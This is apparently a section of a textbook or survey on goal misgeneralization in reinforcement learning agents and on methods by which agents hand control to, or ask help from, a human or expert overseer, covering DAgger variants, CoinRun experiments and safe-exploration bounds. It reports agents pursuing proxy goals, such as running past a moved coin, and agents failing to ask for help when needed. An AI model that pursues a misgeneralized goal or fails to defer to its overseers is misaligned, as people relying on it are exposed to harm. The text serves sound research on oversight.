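The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the training reward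 was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape.

These agents used the actor-critic form of PPO rather than Q-learning. One part of the network (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates the value of each state. The critic's errors still matter for value-based agents. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and adding a coin to the image did not discernibly change them.

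The actor and critic had also learned to rely on different cues. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest values just before the wall. An agent that acted greedily on the critic's values would have stayed there. The experiment therefore shows that a value estimate can depend on the wrong feature, but it does not measure how often a Q-learner would fail this way.

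### Sensors that fail after training

Hardware faults are a different kind of environment shift from the moved coin, and they may occur when no expert is available. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested policies on simulated control tasks with a shifted sensor reading, a dead sensor or steadily increasing noise.

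Their controller combines several networks, each of which receives a different random subset of the sensor readings. Every network suggests an action and a variance, which is low when it is confident. The controller combines the suggestions one at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (next suggestion − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + next variance)

Suppose a healthy network outputs an action of 0.2 with a variance of 0.1, and one that relies on the broken sensor outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.9. Then k is 0.1 and the combined action is 0.28, close to the healthy network's output. After every step, the controller trains each network towards the combined action, with larger corrections for the networks that contributed least to it.

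After a sensor shift, masked networks with extra training returned close to their original performance. Masked networks without that training did not recover, and neither did networks that all received the full set of readings. The method depends on the affected networks outputting high variance, so it would probably not help in CoinRun, where every network could favor going right and output low variance.

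### Handing control to the expert

DAgger lets the learner act even when it is about to crash. Later versions add a gate, which is a rule or a person that determines at each moment whether the learner or the expert acts.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second network acts as the gate. It predicts whether the learner's action is too far from the expert's:

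hand over if ‖learner's action − expert's action‖² > τ

The second network learns from examples where the expert's action is known. It then makes its prediction from the camera image and the learner, without querying the expert. SafeDAgger keeps only the states that this network flags as unsafe, and the expert labels those. If it flags 50 states in a 1,000-step lap, the expert supplies 50 labels, while DAgger would require 1,000.

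In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer labels than DAgger, and its policies completed more laps without a crash and did less damage to the car. The expert was a program with full access to the simulator's state, so the test did not measure a human driver's effort. The gate predicts disagreement with the expert rather than danger. A small steering error beside a cliff may stay below τ and go uncorrected, while a large but harmless error on an empty road triggers a handover.

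A human can judge danger more directly. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a method designed for human experts, a person watches the learner and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. The person keeps full control until the system is safe again, and the method records labels only during these recoveries. This avoids the rapid switching of control in ordinary DAgger, which can feel to a driver like a delay in the steering.

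Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, with fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth, its learner chose about 56% of the actions, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the shared control made the human's labels worse. They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver.

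Ordinary DAgger can collect thousands of states from the aftermath of a mistake, whereas a gated method, which hands control to the expert when the agent nears trouble, mostly collects states from just before the takeover and from the expert's recovery. This protects the equipment and saves the expert work. But the finished HG-DAgger policy drives without a human ready to take over, and it may have been trained on little data from the states that the expert always prevented.

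The approach also requires enough time to react. Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger, and lack of time also limited it in Wang and Kantor's engine-lever simulation.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) tries to make automatic gates more reliable by using a general-purpose reward model, which estimates the robot's progress through the task, to decide when to hand control to the expert. It compares this with ThriftyDAgger, which hands over when a state is unfamiliar or when a learned Q-function rates it as risky, and with Diff-DAgger, which relies on the policy's uncertainty. Its tests of failure detection and further learning used four tasks on which the expert could consistently recover from common failures, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that nobody can recover from.

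### Heaven or Hell

Most of the exploration methods in earlier sections rely on resets. For example, the Q-learning agent went back to the start after falling off the cliff during training. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens without resets. One action leads to high rewards forever (Heaven) and another to low rewards forever (Hell), and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't try both because either outcome is permanent, and if it avoids unfamiliar actions, it could miss Heaven. The agent needs outside help, such as an expert who can show it the right action.

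Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a rule for when to ask. Their learner starts with a list of candidate policies that might describe the expert, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the expert act. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
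2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it lets the expert choose.

Suppose two candidates remain. One brakes with probability 90% and continues with 10%, while the other brakes with 60% and continues with 40%. The learner brakes with probability 60%, continues with 10% and asks the expert with 30%. If the candidates agreed exactly, it would never ask. If any remaining candidate gave an action zero probability, the learner would not take that action on its own.

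Let w be the prior weight of the expert's true policy. The chance that this policy always stays among the remaining candidates is at least 1 − α/w. The learner also asks less and less often, because:

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the true policy survives with at least 99% probability. The limit on the sum is about 5 × 10^15. This guarantees that asking eventually becomes rare, but it is too large to give a useful estimate of when.

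Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which are very unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the learner, as long as the expert's true policy remains among the learner's candidates. The bound weakens over time and falls only slowly as the event becomes rarer for the expert. The expert may act randomly and use the whole history, but the initial list of candidates must contain its exact policy. The result also requires the expert and the environment to respond in the same way whether the expert or the learner chose the earlier actions. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a model of a real demonstrator could ever be exact, and they give no general advice on estimating w, which is needed to set α.

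The learner did far better in the paper's small test than the bounds suggest. In the test, an invented travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The learner had 531,441 candidate policies and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

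### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

Updating weights over every possible expert is often impractical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the distance between inputs instead. In its model, the reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound in this product, so a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

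Asking an expert for help provably does not always prevent catastrophe. If the correct action can vary independently across many small regions of the input space, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps will leave most regions unchecked. In the worst case, catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough run, even though the expert always acts safely.

The positive result needs two main assumptions about the expert, whom they call a mentor. The mentor's fixed policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice must also carry over between similar inputs:

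|risk of the mentor's action for x − risk of the mentor's action for x′, when taken in x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to become about as safe as the mentor.

The algorithm runs an ordinary online learner that proposes an action. It then looks for a similar input where it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the proposals. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. With L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.01, a mistake adds at most one percentage point of risk. As the run gets longer, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

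The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to tasks where actions affect later states and the agent can never start again. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that enters Hell keeps losing reward at every later step. Under some earlier definitions, an agent only had to act well in the states it had reached, so an agent in Hell would count as a success because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

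In a task of T steps, where n numbers describe each state, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Leaving out constants and logarithms, that means the agent asks on about 3% of a million steps when n = 1, 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to cover the whole state space by asking. The method also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is.

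### Does the agent ask in time?

An experiment in CoinRun tests that assumption. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the changed levels. They tried five rules for when to ask, based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action.

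All five uncertainty rules did better than never asking for help. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came early enough to be useful. A separate detector of unusual images did about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better than the five rules when it used the raw screen.

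To see how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more on the changed levels, which would rarely be possible in practice. The rule that used the screen had the agent ask on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's internal features had it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both did far better than random asking, but Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the full reward without representing it.

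Several of the same researchers later built YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). It covers a range of environments and tests whether an agent can learn when to hand over control without access to the expert during training. Both the expert and the changed environment are new to the agent at test time.
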